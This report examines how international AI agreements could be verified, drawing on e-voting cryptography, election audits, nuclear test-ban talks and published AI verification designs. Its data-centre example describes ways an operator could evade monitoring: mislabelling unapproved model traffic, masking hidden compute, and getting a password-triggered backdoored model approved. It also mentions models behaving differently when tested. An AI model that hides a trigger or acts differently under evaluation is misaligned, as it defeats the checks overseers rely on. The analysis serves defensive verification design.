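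Swiss Post's software created numbers like *G* by raising a public number to a random power, so it computed the dangerous secret itself, and security depended on erasing it. Lewis, Pereira and Teague published an example in which the server turned votes for candidates 2, 2, 3 and 7 into votes for 2, 3, 3 and 7. This changed the winner, and the proof still passed. The server also had to know the random numbers behind the votes it changed, which it could get from infected computers.

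Two weeks later, *How not to prove your election outcome* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) reported a mistake in the system's use of the Fiat–Shamir method. A prover has to hash the whole statement it is proving, but the software left part of it out. A cheat could work out the proof first, choose the missing part to fit, and so falsely prove the correctness of a decryption that turned valid votes into nonsense. *Addendum to How not to prove your election outcome* (also by Lewis, Pereira and Teague) reported that an infected computer could use the same weakness to submit a nonsense vote while the voter received the right codes.

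The published proof methods behind the system were sound, but the software broke their assumptions, apparently because its developers didn't fully understand them. Scytl had a formal proof of security, but the proof assumed that the shuffle was sound. Lewis and colleagues saw no evidence of sabotage, though they noted that a clever saboteur would plant a flaw that looked like an accident.

The design had faults too. In *How not to prove your election outcome*, Haines, Lewis and colleagues found that the facts a voter's computer had to prove did not guarantee a valid vote, even if every proof was sound. They also found that one dishonest server component, working with an infected computer, could defeat the check on the codes, an attack the system was supposed to withstand.

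Outsiders found these flaws because Swiss rules required Swiss Post to publish the code. At least two other researchers found the shuffle flaw independently. One of the weaknesses was also in an older version that several cantons had used in binding votes, and another was in a system used for a state election in New South Wales. Many other countries bought software from the same company without publishing the code.

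Swiss Post's e-voting system was unavailable for the vote of May 2019, and trials resumed only in June 2023 (Swiss Federal Chancellery, *Media releases*). Before trials resumed, Cortier, Debant and Gaudry found that dishonest authorities could secretly learn the votes of people they chose (*A privacy attack on the SwissPost e-voting system*). Swiss Post now invites hackers to attack the system every year. In 2026 they reported six weaknesses and earned 38,000 francs (Netzwoche, *Ethische Hacker finden 6 Bugs im E-Voting-System der Post*, 2026). None of the weaknesses was critical, but one was high-risk (Swissinfo, *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities*, 2026).

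### Ballots that nobody could open

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members invent many of these methods, uses Helios to elect its board. After voting closed in November 2025, the IACR could not decrypt the result because one of three trustees had lost his share of the key. All three shares were required so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes. In *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, Schneier identifies the trustee who lost his share as Moti Yung.

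The mathematics and software worked as designed, but a person made a mistake and the association's rules did not allow for one. The IACR (2025) held the vote again from 21 November to 20 December. In future, any two of the three shares will be enough to decrypt the result, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025). If each trustee had a 2 percent chance of losing a share, this change would cut the risk of a failed election from about 6 percent to about 0.1 percent. However, it also allows two dishonest trustees to read the votes, which previously required all three.

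The Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt had a similar problem in March 2026, when it could not decrypt 2,048 online votes in a national referendum. A spokesperson said officials had the correct code, but none of their three USB sticks worked (Swissinfo, *E-voting debacle in Basel*, 2026). According to the official account, which Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026) examines, the sticks were at fault and not Swiss Post's system.

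Who or what failed is less clear than in the IACR case. The public prosecutor reported an initial suspicion of electoral fraud, and the canton ordered an outside investigation, according to Swissinfo's *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted* (2026). Nothing published so far suggests that the mathematics failed. The missing votes could not have changed the national results, but the people who cast them lost their say. At the end of November, Basel's trials were still suspended, while five other cantons planned to expand theirs, according to Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026).

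### Software independence

In 2006, Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed testing whether voting systems are software-independent. A system passes if an undetected change or error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change or error in the result. The software may fail, as long as people can detect any resulting error in the outcome by some other means.

Antrim County, Michigan, had such a failure in 2020. The first results from the strongly Republican county put Joe Biden about 3,000 votes ahead. Officials had changed some of the ballots shortly before the election but had not updated all the machines to match, so the software credited votes to the wrong candidates. The paper ballots were unaffected. A full hand count showed that Donald Trump had won the county by about 3,800 votes, which differed from the corrected margin by only 12 votes.

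A system based on proofs can also pass the test, because anyone can check the proofs with their own software. The Swiss system of 2019 failed it. Lewis and colleagues concluded that auditors could not have detected the manipulation by checking the shuffle proof differently. An independent program that followed the same specification would also have accepted the false proofs.

Rivest and Wack call a system strongly software-independent if officials can also correct an error without holding the election again. Antrim County could correct its error because it had paper ballots, but the IACR had only encrypted ballots and had to hold its election again.

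### Two ways to audit 100,000 ballots

Paper ballots help only if someone checks them. A risk-limiting audit examines a random sample of them and continues until there is strong evidence that the announced winner really won. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will approve a wrong winner.

Suppose that officials report 55,000 votes for Adams and 45,000 for Brown, and the risk limit is 5 percent. In a ballot-polling audit, the auditors draw ballots at random and keep a score that starts at 1. They multiply it by 1.1 for each Adams ballot (0.55 ÷ 0.50) and by 0.9 for each Brown ballot (0.45 ÷ 0.50). They stop when the score reaches 20. If the first 600 ballots include 330 for Adams and 270 for Brown, the score is

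1.1³³⁰ × 0.9²⁷⁰ ≈ 20.2,

which is just enough. If the reported result is right, the audit needs about 600 ballots on average.

The target is 20 so that a wrong result has at most a 1 in 20 chance of passing the audit. In a tie, the score is as likely to rise by a tenth as to fall by a tenth, like a gambler's money in a fair bet. A gambler who starts with 1 euro and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever having 20 euros. If Brown really won, the score is even less likely to reach 20. If the score stays below 20, the auditors keep drawing ballots and may end up counting them all by hand.

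A comparison audit needs far fewer ballots, but the machine must have kept a record of each ballot that auditors can match to the paper. If Adams's lead of 10,000 is false, at least 5,000 records must be wrong, because even the largest error, recording a Brown vote as an Adams vote, shifts the lead by only two. That is at least 5 percent of the records, so the chance that 59 random ballots include none with a wrong record is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. Methods that allow for a few harmless errors need slightly more than 60 ballots.

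A close race takes much more work to audit. With a lead of one percentage point, ballot polling needs about 60,000 ballots on average and a comparison audit about 600. The number of votes cast hardly affects these figures unless the election is small. Georgia's presidential race in 2020 was so close that the state counted all five million ballots by hand for its audit. The count confirmed that Biden had won and turned up more than 5,000 ballots that four counties had left out.

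Both methods assume that the paper shows what voters wanted. In a North Carolina congressional race in 2018, people working for a political operative illegally collected postal ballots and filled some in. The Republican candidate led by 905 votes, and a perfect audit of the paper would have confirmed that lead. Investigators uncovered the fraud through strange patterns in the postal vote and interviews with witnesses, and the state ordered a new election. The paper can also be wrong if a machine prints it and few voters check the printout, as in Bernhard's experiment.

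### What observers catch and what they miss

Observers can see that a ballot box starts out empty, that officials check each voter's name, and that nobody opens the box before the count. In many countries, rival parties send their own agents. This mutual inspection works well partly because ballots carry no names, so agents can watch every ballot being counted without learning how anyone voted.

Observers seem to deter fraud where they are present. Susan Hyde studied Armenia's 2003 presidential election, in which international observers visited polling stations chosen almost at random. In the first round, the president's share of the vote was about 6 percentage points lower at the stations they visited. But fraud can move elsewhere. In a 2008 experiment during voter registration in Ghana, Nahomi Ichino and Matthias Schündeln found fewer irregularities at centres with observers and signs that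 some had shifted to centres nearby.

What happens inside computers is harder to observe. In August 2017, several international missions gave broadly favourable accounts of voting in Kenya's presidential election. About three weeks later, the Supreme Court annulled the election, mainly because of how the electoral commission had transmitted and verified the results. The commission had not provided the full server access that the court had ordered.

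Observers can get around this problem by copying the results at each polling station and adding them up themselves. Venezuela's opposition did this in 2024 and published printed tallies from more than 80 percent of the voting machines, which showed its candidate winning by about two to one. The authorities declared President Nicolás Maduro the winner anyway and never published results by polling station. The opposition had strong evidence of the real result but could not enforce that result.

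### How far the comparison with AI goes

In an election, millions of people have a reason to check the result. If a million people vote online and 5 percent verify their votes, the system has to pass 50,000 checks. A model that a company uses only for its own research has no outside users to check it. Few voters could examine a shuffle proof themselves, and a related difficulty led Germany's constitutional court to reject voting computers in 2009. But rival parties can hire experts to examine the proof.

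Rivals in an election also agree on what to count. They may argue about a smudged ballot, but they accept that the candidate with more votes should win. The parties to an AI agreement would first have to settle what counts as a single training run.

Election auditors can also work out the smallest amount of fraud they need to detect. In the example above, fraud affecting fewer than 5 percent of the ballots could not have changed the winner. A limit on training has no such margin, because a single forbidden run violates it.

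AI has no natural equivalent of the paper ballot. A voter marks the paper before any machine counts it, and officials can go back to it months later. A data centre produces no independent record unless somebody installs network taps or current sensors before the work starts. Examining that record is also riskier, because it can include a model's weights, whereas a ballot reveals almost nothing once it is separated from the voter's name.

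Lost evidence would cause more trouble in AI verification than in elections. Basel's officials knew that 2,048 votes were missing and could compare that number with the national margins. A verifier that could not open 2,048 records from a data centre would not know how serious the hidden work was. The IACR's trustee had no apparent reason to lose his key, but a company that had broken an agreement might lose one on purpose. The parties would need to decide in advance how many unreadable records count as a violation.

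The Swiss flaws are more directly relevant to AI, because many proofs of AI outputs also use commitments and the Fiat–Shamir method. Haines and colleagues warn that the same mistakes could affect uses other than voting. If the United States and China each wrote their own program to check such proofs, they would be safer from bugs in either program, but not from a mistake in the specification both followed. Publishing the specification and code would let outsiders look for such mistakes, and would reveal nothing about the models.

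## Would political leaders believe a proof they cannot check?

A president who receives a zero-knowledge proof from a rival state can't check it personally. An adviser checks it with a program and reports that the rival is keeping its promise. The president still has to trust an expert, as with an international inspector. A sceptic could therefore say that the president gains nothing from the mathematics.

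A president who cannot check a proof can still choose the experts who check it. The United States could give the same proof to an intelligence agency, a national laboratory and a university, and ask each to write its own program to check it. An article in Lawfare adds that all parties can examine the checking code in full before they use it, but cannot examine a human inspector as completely.

With a proof, political leaders can trust their own government's experts instead of a foreign or neutral party. This helps the United States and China more than a country with few cryptographers, which might have to rely on an ally's. Even a large country's experts can disagree or be wrong, as American presidents found when they tried to ban nuclear tests.

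### Three inspections or seven

From 1958 to 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground tests were the hardest to detect, because a distant instrument may record an explosion and an earthquake in much the same way. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to discuss how to tell the two apart. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the scientists had data from only one underground nuclear explosion.

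They still agreed on a network of 160 to 170 land stations, supplemented by ships. The network was expected to identify 90 percent of events as large as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the American side at 100.

Within months, new American tests made the network look much weaker. In 1959 the US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the real number was about zero. Another American, Albert Latter, calculated that exploding a bomb in a large cavity might make its signal 300 times weaker. A US government panel thought a factor of ten more likely. Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it.

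Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy had their own experts, but the experts disagreed. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe thought a test ban carried little risk for the United States, while the physicist Edward Teller warned that cheaters would have the advantage. Neither president could resolve the disagreement by examining the seismic records himself.

The two governments ended up bargaining over how many times a year each side's inspectors could visit the other's territory. In 1960, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the United States proposed 20 visits and the Soviet Union proposed three. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, and the Soviet Union said it might accept two or three. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both final numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. Science played some part, since the American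 figure of 20 had started as 30 percent of the expected unidentified events.

By 1962 the United States expected 10 to 15 unidentified seismic events a year in the Soviet Union that were large enough to concern it. Suppose that one year brought 12 unidentified earthquakes and one secret test, and that inspectors chose at random which to visit. Seven inspections would have a 54 percent chance (7 in 13) of finding the test, and three would have a 23 percent chance. With three secret tests instead of one, the chances of finding at least one would rise to 88 and 52 percent. Even after scientists calculate these figures, a government still has to decide what chance of detection is good enough.

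The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests, and countries carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor such tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963.

A cryptographic proof would remove one part of this argument, because its chance of accepting a false claim can be too small to bargain over. The parties to an AI agreement could still argue about how many answers to sample, which data centres to include and how much unexplained computing to tolerate. Opponents could call any remaining gap in verification unacceptable, as opponents of the test ban did.

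### Inspectors in Iraq

Human inspectors have trouble persuading leaders too. UNMOVIC, the UN commission that replaced UNSCOM, resumed inspections in Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 its head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of the mobile weapons laboratories that intelligence agencies had described, and that the remaining work would take months. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme and said that documents about an alleged uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic.

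Nine days later, US Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. The invasion began on 20 March. A long American-led search later found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear weapons programme.

Iraq had deceived earlier inspectors for years, so American officials could say that inspectors found no evidence because Iraq had hidden it well. Blix also acknowledged that Iraq had not accounted for all its old weapons material. The US government may have had other reasons for war that no inspection could have changed, so the case doesn't show how much difference better evidence would have made.

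The case of Iraq weakens the argument for relying on one's own experts. American intelligence agencies had judged that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, but the international inspectors turned out to be closer to the truth. A government that trusts only its own experts can miss outside evidence that they are wrong.

The inspectors' reports still mattered to other governments. France, Germany and Russia argued for giving inspections more time, and the United States and Britain failed to win Security Council support for a resolution authorising war. A proof that many states can check could likewise make it politically harder for a leader to ignore the evidence, though it couldn't force them to act on it.

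### Why Germany rejected voting computers

About two million Germans voted on computers in the 2005 parliamentary election. The machines stored votes only electronically and printed only totals. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2009) let the election result stand but ruled that using these machines was unconstitutional, because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election reliably and without specialist knowledge.

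The court based this on the role of elections in a democracy. Voters hand power to a parliament, so they must be able to check for themselves that the transfer was lawful, without relying on the government's assurance. The court also noted that one software error could affect many machines at once, whereas large-scale fraud with paper ballots takes considerable effort and is likely to be discovered.

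Official testing of the machines did not meet this standard, and publishing test reports or source code would not have either. Only specialists could assess such material, and the tests took place long before anyone voted. The court would accept machines that also produced a paper record each voter could check. It left open whether other technical methods could satisfy the rule.

The ruling doesn't apply to treaties. An AI agreement isn't a parliamentary election, and citizens already rely on specialists to count missiles and analyse earthquakes. But the court's worry about shared software is also relevant to proofs, as is its objection to relying on tests done long beforehand.

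A US treaty also has to persuade more people than the president's advisers, because the Senate must approve it by a two-thirds vote. According to Richards and Zavales, support in Congress for a comprehensive test ban appeared too weak in 1963, even if the two sides had agreed on inspections. Senators might find a count of chips or a sealed door easier to understand than a zero-knowledge proof, even if the proof is stronger evidence.

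### Do audits make voters more confident?

MIT Election Data and Science Lab's *Election Audits* (2023) notes that people often claim audits raise public confidence, but that very little research has tested this. Existing experiments suggest that a sound check can fail to reassure people.

Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann (2021), in *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits*, asked 105 people in the United States about an imaginary election with roughly three million votes. At first, 70 percent thought a risk-limiting audit would strengthen their confidence in the result. That share fell to 44 percent after the researchers told them that auditors would reach 99 percent certainty by examining between 51 and 2,372 ballots, depending on the margin. Before hearing this, the typical participant who gave a figure had suggested checking about 7 percent of the ballots, or some 200,000.

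A leader might react in the same way to the claim that 3,000 proofs are enough to check billions of AI answers. Checking more proofs than the mathematics requires could reassure the leader, and at FlashProve's speed 30,000 proofs would take one GPU only a few days. Participants also said they would be more confident if the number came from a published scientific method, independent experts or an agreement among all the parties.

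A larger study, *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* (Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, 2023), surveyed 2,000 Americans. Some learned only that a Democrat had won a presidential election, while others also learned that an audit had confirmed the result. Hearing about the audit made no measurable difference. Telling people that the audit had changed the vote count by 0.02 or 1 percent slightly raised their confidence that the right candidate had won. But the information people received explained less than 1 percent of the variation in their answers.

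The same people then chose between pairs of counties with different audits. Publishing the audit's results increased confidence more than any other feature, and keeping them from the public reduced it. Outside contractors also increased confidence on average, but Democrats trusted them less. Jaffe and colleagues link this to the outsiders Republican politicians had hired to re-examine the 2020 vote in Arizona and Wisconsin.

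How officials present the results also matters. Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026), in *Election Transparency*, studied 2,439 Florida voters and showed some of them either their county's audit report or an interactive website with ballot images. They conclude that seeing an audit can raise confidence and that the interactive format is promising.

Evidence on cryptographic voting is weaker. Zollinger, Rønne and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligo ut Confido*, tested a system called Selene on 300 people in Britain. Each voter could look up their vote with a private number, or show a false number to somebody trying to buy their vote. Trust averaged 47 points out of 80, which they classed as low. The 54 people who used the false number correctly in a later game had given the system an average of 51 points, compared with 46 among the rest. Understanding may increase trust, but people who already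 trusted the system may also have paid more attention.

Voters can also trust a system they misunderstand. *Secure and Verifiable Electronic Voting in Practice* (2015) reports a survey from an Australian state election in which 75 percent preferred the verifiable system to paper, but more than half wrongly believed their receipt revealed how they had voted. *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* (2016) describes a study in which participants saw no need to verify their votes if the website carried official branding.

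No published experiment appears to have tested whether cryptographic evidence persuades government officials. Studies of voters are a poor substitute, because officials have technical staff and more reason to suspect a rival state than most voters have to suspect their county. Researchers could test this by giving officials the same finding about a data centre and randomly attributing it to a proof, a neutral inspector or their own national laboratory.

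### Agreeing on the evidence before a crisis

Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, draws three warnings from the history of arms control.

1. Access that reassures one state can expose another state's secrets.
2. Better analysis can detect more cheating, but it can also extract more secrets from the same data.
3. Technical evidence cannot decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

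Daley argues that these problems make each other worse. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more uncertainty. Opponents of the agreement then use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Zero-knowledge proofs can weaken this cycle by revealing less, though their timing can still leak information.

Daley proposes that the two sides test their methods together before their negotiating positions harden. They would agree in advance which kinds of cheating to try, disclose who paid for the tests and let others repeat them. An opponent who later claimed a method was easy to defeat would have to address the test results. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 did something similar for nuclear tests.

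Tests can also expose bad rules. In 1960 the Soviet Union proposed that inspectors not visit any seismic event deeper than 60 km, reasoning that it had to be an earthquake. The following year the United States exploded a nuclear device about 350 metres underground in New Mexico. Seismologists estimated its depth from their readings at about 130 km, so the proposed rule would have classified a nuclear explosion as an earthquake.

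The parties should also learn how many false alarms to expect. Suppose that rehearsals with honest operators produce an average of two a month, at random. Three or more would occur in about a third of months and need not cause a crisis. Ten or more would occur by chance in only about one month in 20,000. Leaders who knew these figures beforehand would be less likely to mistake a faulty sensor for a violation. Somebody would still have to investigate every alarm, because otherwise a cheat could hide a violation among the expected false alarms.

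Leaders also need advisers who can explain such figures and say where the science ends. At Geneva in 1958, the American delegation consisted of scientists and three fairly junior diplomats, while the Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat. The Americans thought the meeting would explore whether a treaty was feasible, but the Soviets treated it as a formality on the way to one. Richards and Zavales argue that governments repeatedly asked technical experts to settle questions that were really political.

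Panda and James McKeon (2026) reach a similar view in *Trust, but P(verify)*, drawing on experience in nuclear policy. They argue that politics has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification and will probably be the main one for AI too. They recommend assembling technical advisers and doing the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely. They also propose an exchange between verification experts.

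The test-ban talks offer some support for such exchanges. In 1962 three American and three Soviet scientists at an unofficial conference suggested sealed, automatic earthquake recorders to operate inside each country. The Soviet government adopted the idea within months, and the two sides discussed where to put the recorders but could not agree on how many. When the final negotiations opened in Moscow in July 1963, the American delegation included one seismologist, Frank Press. The delegation tried to arrange for him to meet Soviet seismologists but was told they were all out of town or otherwise unavailable.

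## How would a combined system divide the work?

Most published designs for verifying AI agreements combine people, monitoring equipment and cryptography. They differ mainly in how much an agreement would rely on people. A leader who doubts a cryptographic proof may find it easier to believe if inspectors and an intelligence agency have reached the same conclusion.

### The published designs

The most detailed design is the one that Baker and colleagues wrote for RAND, an American research organisation. It divides verification into four tasks. The verifier has to confirm that the prover's declared computations happened as described, that they followed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. The paper then describes six layers, each of which could in principle handle all four tasks:

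1. security features inside AI chips
2. network taps
3. sensors that measure power use and similar signals, backed by recomputation
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence agencies.

The first three layers rely on machines and the last three on people. Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programmes "implementation-ready". They expect that states could get around the technical layers until research has made substantial progress, which depends on funding, pilot projects and serious attempts to break the equipment.

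In the Oxford design by Harack and colleagues, machines do nearly all the routine checking. Hardware in the prover's data centre produces commitments to the centre's computations or network traffic. A second data centre, on neutral ground and guarded by both sides, then receives the real data, confirms that it matches the commitments and runs the verifier's secret tests on it. People inspect the hardware in both places. If the automatic tests are inconclusive, human assessors could examine the data and report a single bit, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides can see from outside. The assessors might then have to agree not to work for any government or leading AI company for several years.

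Harack and colleagues think that focused work could produce the monitoring devices in as little as several months, while new features inside AI chips would take several years. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) expects a complete system to take "a few years". That assumes a serious effort, so the date will keep moving back until governments make one. Harack considers today's protected hardware good enough to start with for ordinary commercial models, but would not trust it with state secrets.

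Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put more weight on physical access, which they say can often replace technical tools that don't exist yet. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. According to MIRI's *Summary* of their report, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately, but most of the technical methods would need years of research. One possible exception is a secure processor attached to each AI chip to monitor it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

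The newest proposal, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), comes from Chinese and Western researchers. It distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which roughly correspond to auditors, cryptography and monitored hardware, and describes the three as complementary but at different stages of maturity. Finding arrangements that both countries accept will take more research, testing and talks with officials and companies. The Chinese scholar Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, also favours combining methods, using cryptographic evidence and tamper-evident records alongside tests that third parties can repeat.

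The similarities between the RAND, Oxford and MIRI designs are weaker evidence than they appear, because Miles Brundage worked on the RAND and Oxford papers and Scher worked on the Oxford and MIRI papers.

### "This site serves only approved models"

Suppose a country promises that a data centre with 10,000 AI chips will serve only approved models. A combined system could check this as follows.

1. Experts whom both sides accept test each model and add the fingerprint of its weights to a list of approved models.
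2. Inspectors count the chips, trace the cables, and install taps, current sensors and seals.
3. The taps fingerprint all traffic, and the operator commits to a record of every question, every answer and the model that produced it.
4. The verifier picks records at random. The operator proves that each answer came from an approved model, or computers in a guarded room repeat the work.
5. Auditors compare the recorded work with what 10,000 chips could have done, and ask about any difference.
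6. Employees can report violations privately, while intelligence agencies look for undeclared sites.

Even slight retraining changes a model's fingerprint, so a company that updated its model every week would need 52 approvals a year. AI chips also fail often. Harack and colleagues point out that an inspector might have to be present for each replacement, and they don't know how much this would slow the site down.

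Say the operator wants to use 500 of the chips to run an unapproved model for its own researchers. It could mix the model's answers with ordinary traffic and record them under an approved model's name. If the unapproved model's answers made up 5 percent of the total, 100 random checks would have a 99.4 percent chance of including at least one. If the operator left them out of the record instead, the taps would hold fingerprints of traffic that it couldn't explain.

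The researchers could instead work inside the building, so that nothing passed the taps. The 500 chips would then use 12,000 chip-hours a day that the record didn't account for. The operator could hide this by overstating how long its other jobs took. This might work, because Dean and Larsen hoped only to limit the error in such accounts to about 6 percent, and the secret work would take up only 5 percent.

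The operator could also get the dangerous model approved. Harack and colleagues describe training code that makes a model perform poorly unless a question contains a secret password. If that model were approved, every later check would correctly confirm that the site was serving the approved model. An expert who read the training code might notice the trick, but this code is among the prover's most valuable secrets.

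Finally, the operator could move the work to another building. The promise about this site would still be true but would no longer serve its purpose, so the agreement would also need a rule about undeclared sites.

The table shows which part of the system mainly answers each of the five trust questions.

| Trust question | Main source of the answer | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Sampled proofs or recomputation | Everyone's software follows the same mistaken specification |
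| Binding | Commitments, and taps that inspectors have sealed in place | Inspectors miss a cable |
| Completeness | At the site, a comparison of recorded work with the chips' capacity; elsewhere, whistleblowers and intelligence | Only a few people know about a small violation |
| Secrecy | Zero-knowledge proofs and strict limits on what leaves the guarded room | An inspector remembers a secret, or a device contains a hidden transmitter |
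| Relevance | The experts who approve models | A model behaves differently when tested |

### Insiders and intelligence agencies

People are the main defence against violations that leave no trace in the monitored equipment. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protection alongside software and hardware methods, and Amodo wants technical schemes to work with whistleblowers, audits and intelligence.

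In the RAND design, employees could privately see some of what their employer had declared and say whether it was true. Regular in-person meetings with verifiers would make it harder for a government to stop employees from speaking. The verifiers would ask only about agreed subjects, to limit what else they learned. They might also offer employees rewards.

Such a programme works best when many people know about a violation. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Suppose that 300 people know about a forbidden model and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is

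1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

If AI did most of the work and only 20 people knew, the chance would fall to 18 percent. The 1 percent figure is invented. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, but a government could silence all of them at once by threatening their families.

Harack and colleagues consider this kind of pressure a serious problem. They expect whistleblowers to help in relatively open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not in armies or secret government projects. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, though they too say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes work. For a treaty between rivals, the more cautious view seems right, because employees would have to expose a government that also controls the police.

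Interviews may catch people who would never volunteer information, since conspirators have to keep their stories consistent. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

A single tip from an employee can make the technical checks much more effective. Random sampling has almost no chance of finding one forbidden answer among billions, but if an employee names the server and the hour, the verifier can recompute that server's recorded work for that hour in about the same time on a similar machine. The technical records also protect the operator, because they can show that a resentful employee's accusation is false.

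Intelligence agencies don't need the prover's permission to gather evidence. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies instead of finding them itself. Countries with weaker agencies would depend on other countries' findings, and might not be able to check the sources. The rivalry between the largest powers could still reassure them somewhat, since the United States and China would each want to expose the other's cheating.

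The United States used UNSCOM's weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on the Iraqi government, so an agreement would need to separate inspection from espionage. Intelligence agencies could tell inspectors where to look, but inspectors should not collect information for them.

### Three layers catch more and leak more

Suppose an agreement has three independent layers, and each would catch a particular violation half the time. The chance that at least one catches it is

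1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 percent.

Harack and colleagues give a similar example. If a cheat has a 20 percent chance of evading one method and a 5 percent chance of evading another, its chance of evading both is 1 percent.

The same arithmetic works against secrecy. If each of the three layers has a 5 percent chance of leaking something valuable, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 percent.

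The table extends the example to six layers, the number in the RAND design.

| Independent layers | Chance of catching the violation | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 75% | 10% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 14% |
| 4 | 94% | 19% |
| 5 | 97% | 23% |
| 6 | 98% | 26% |

The fifth layer adds about 3 percentage points of detection and 4 points of leak risk. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm a leak would do compared with an undetected violation.

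The layers of a combined system differ in how much confidential information they risk exposing. A seal on a server cabinet shows whether somebody has opened it but reveals nothing about the computations inside, whereas a human assessor who reads training code may remember it for life. Negotiators could therefore start with the methods that reveal least and call in assessors only when other evidence suggests a violation.

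Layers also share weaknesses. Suppose all three layers rely on the same list of buildings, and one violation in five happens in a building that isn't on it. Each layer could still catch half of all violations by catching 62.5 percent of those in listed buildings. Together the three would catch

0.8 × (1 − 0.375³) ≈ 76 percent,

about as many as two independent layers. However many layers the parties added, they could never catch more than 80 percent. Shared weaknesses can also reduce the chance of a leak, because there are fewer separate ways for a secret to escape.

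Some shared weaknesses are less obvious than a missing building. Two proof systems may use the same elliptic curve, or the taps and the computers that check their records may contain chips from the same manufacturer. Because two methods can look different and still fail together, the parties would have to search for such overlaps deliberately.

A cheater can also choose where to cheat. If the layers catch 87.5 percent of violations at known sites but only 30 percent at hidden ones, a sensible cheater will build a hidden site. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a system by the task it performs worst. In this example, the parties should spend their next million dollars on tracking chips rather than on a fourth way to monitor a known data centre.

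### Objections to combining methods

Adding a method makes a combined system more reliable if that method can catch a violation on its own. If the conclusion depends on every method working, adding one introduces more trust assumptions and makes the system less reliable. In the data-centre example, random samples are poor evidence if the taps missed a cable, and even perfect taps achieve little if the experts approved the wrong model. If a conclusion depends on five steps, each with an independent 95 percent chance of working, the chance that all five work is about 77 percent.

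Two secure parts can also become insecure when engineers connect them. Harack and colleagues give an example from their own design. The prover encrypts traffic inside its data centre and later reveals the key at the neutral site so that the computers there can read the records. If the prover used a chip's permanent secret key for this, revealing it would undermine the protection of everything else on that chip. They suggest using a new key for each job.

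A combined system can also leave nobody responsible for a failure. Suppose the verifier can't read 2 percent of the records. The operator blames the taps, their manufacturer blames the installation, and the inspectors say the seals were intact. An agreement could reduce this problem by naming one organisation responsible for each part. When evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks in one place. Finally, it could demand a temporary shutdown or impose a partial penalty.

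One proposal is to require cloud providers to report violations by their customers. A provider that had good reason to know about a violation but didn't report it would then look like an accomplice.

The public may also give a weak audit more credit because part of it is mathematical. A company could describe a safety score as "cryptographically verified" even if a friendly evaluator had chosen an easy test. This danger is realistic because choosing good tests is still difficult. MIRI says that, as of 2026, AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

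Publishing a separate verdict on each of the five trust questions, instead of a single seal of approval, would make it harder to hide differences in the strength of the evidence. The company could claim strong evidence that the score was correct, but readers would see that the score's relevance depended on the opinion of a few evaluators.

### When is one method enough?

A customer who wants to know which model answered a question needs only a proof or an attestation for that answer. The customer doesn't need to know what the company's other chips were doing, so completeness doesn't matter. Harack says existing protected hardware could help show which model answered.

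Inspectors alone could check a power meter and walk through the halls to confirm that a data centre is switched off. They could also count its chips without cryptography, though they would need cameras or repeated visits to make sure nobody moved the chips afterwards.

Claims about what a company did are generally easier to check than claims about what it didn't do. To show that it used at least a million GPU-hours for safety research, a company only has to provide evidence of that work. The verifier can ignore hidden data centres, because their existence would not make the claim false. An auditor would still have to decide what counts as safety research.

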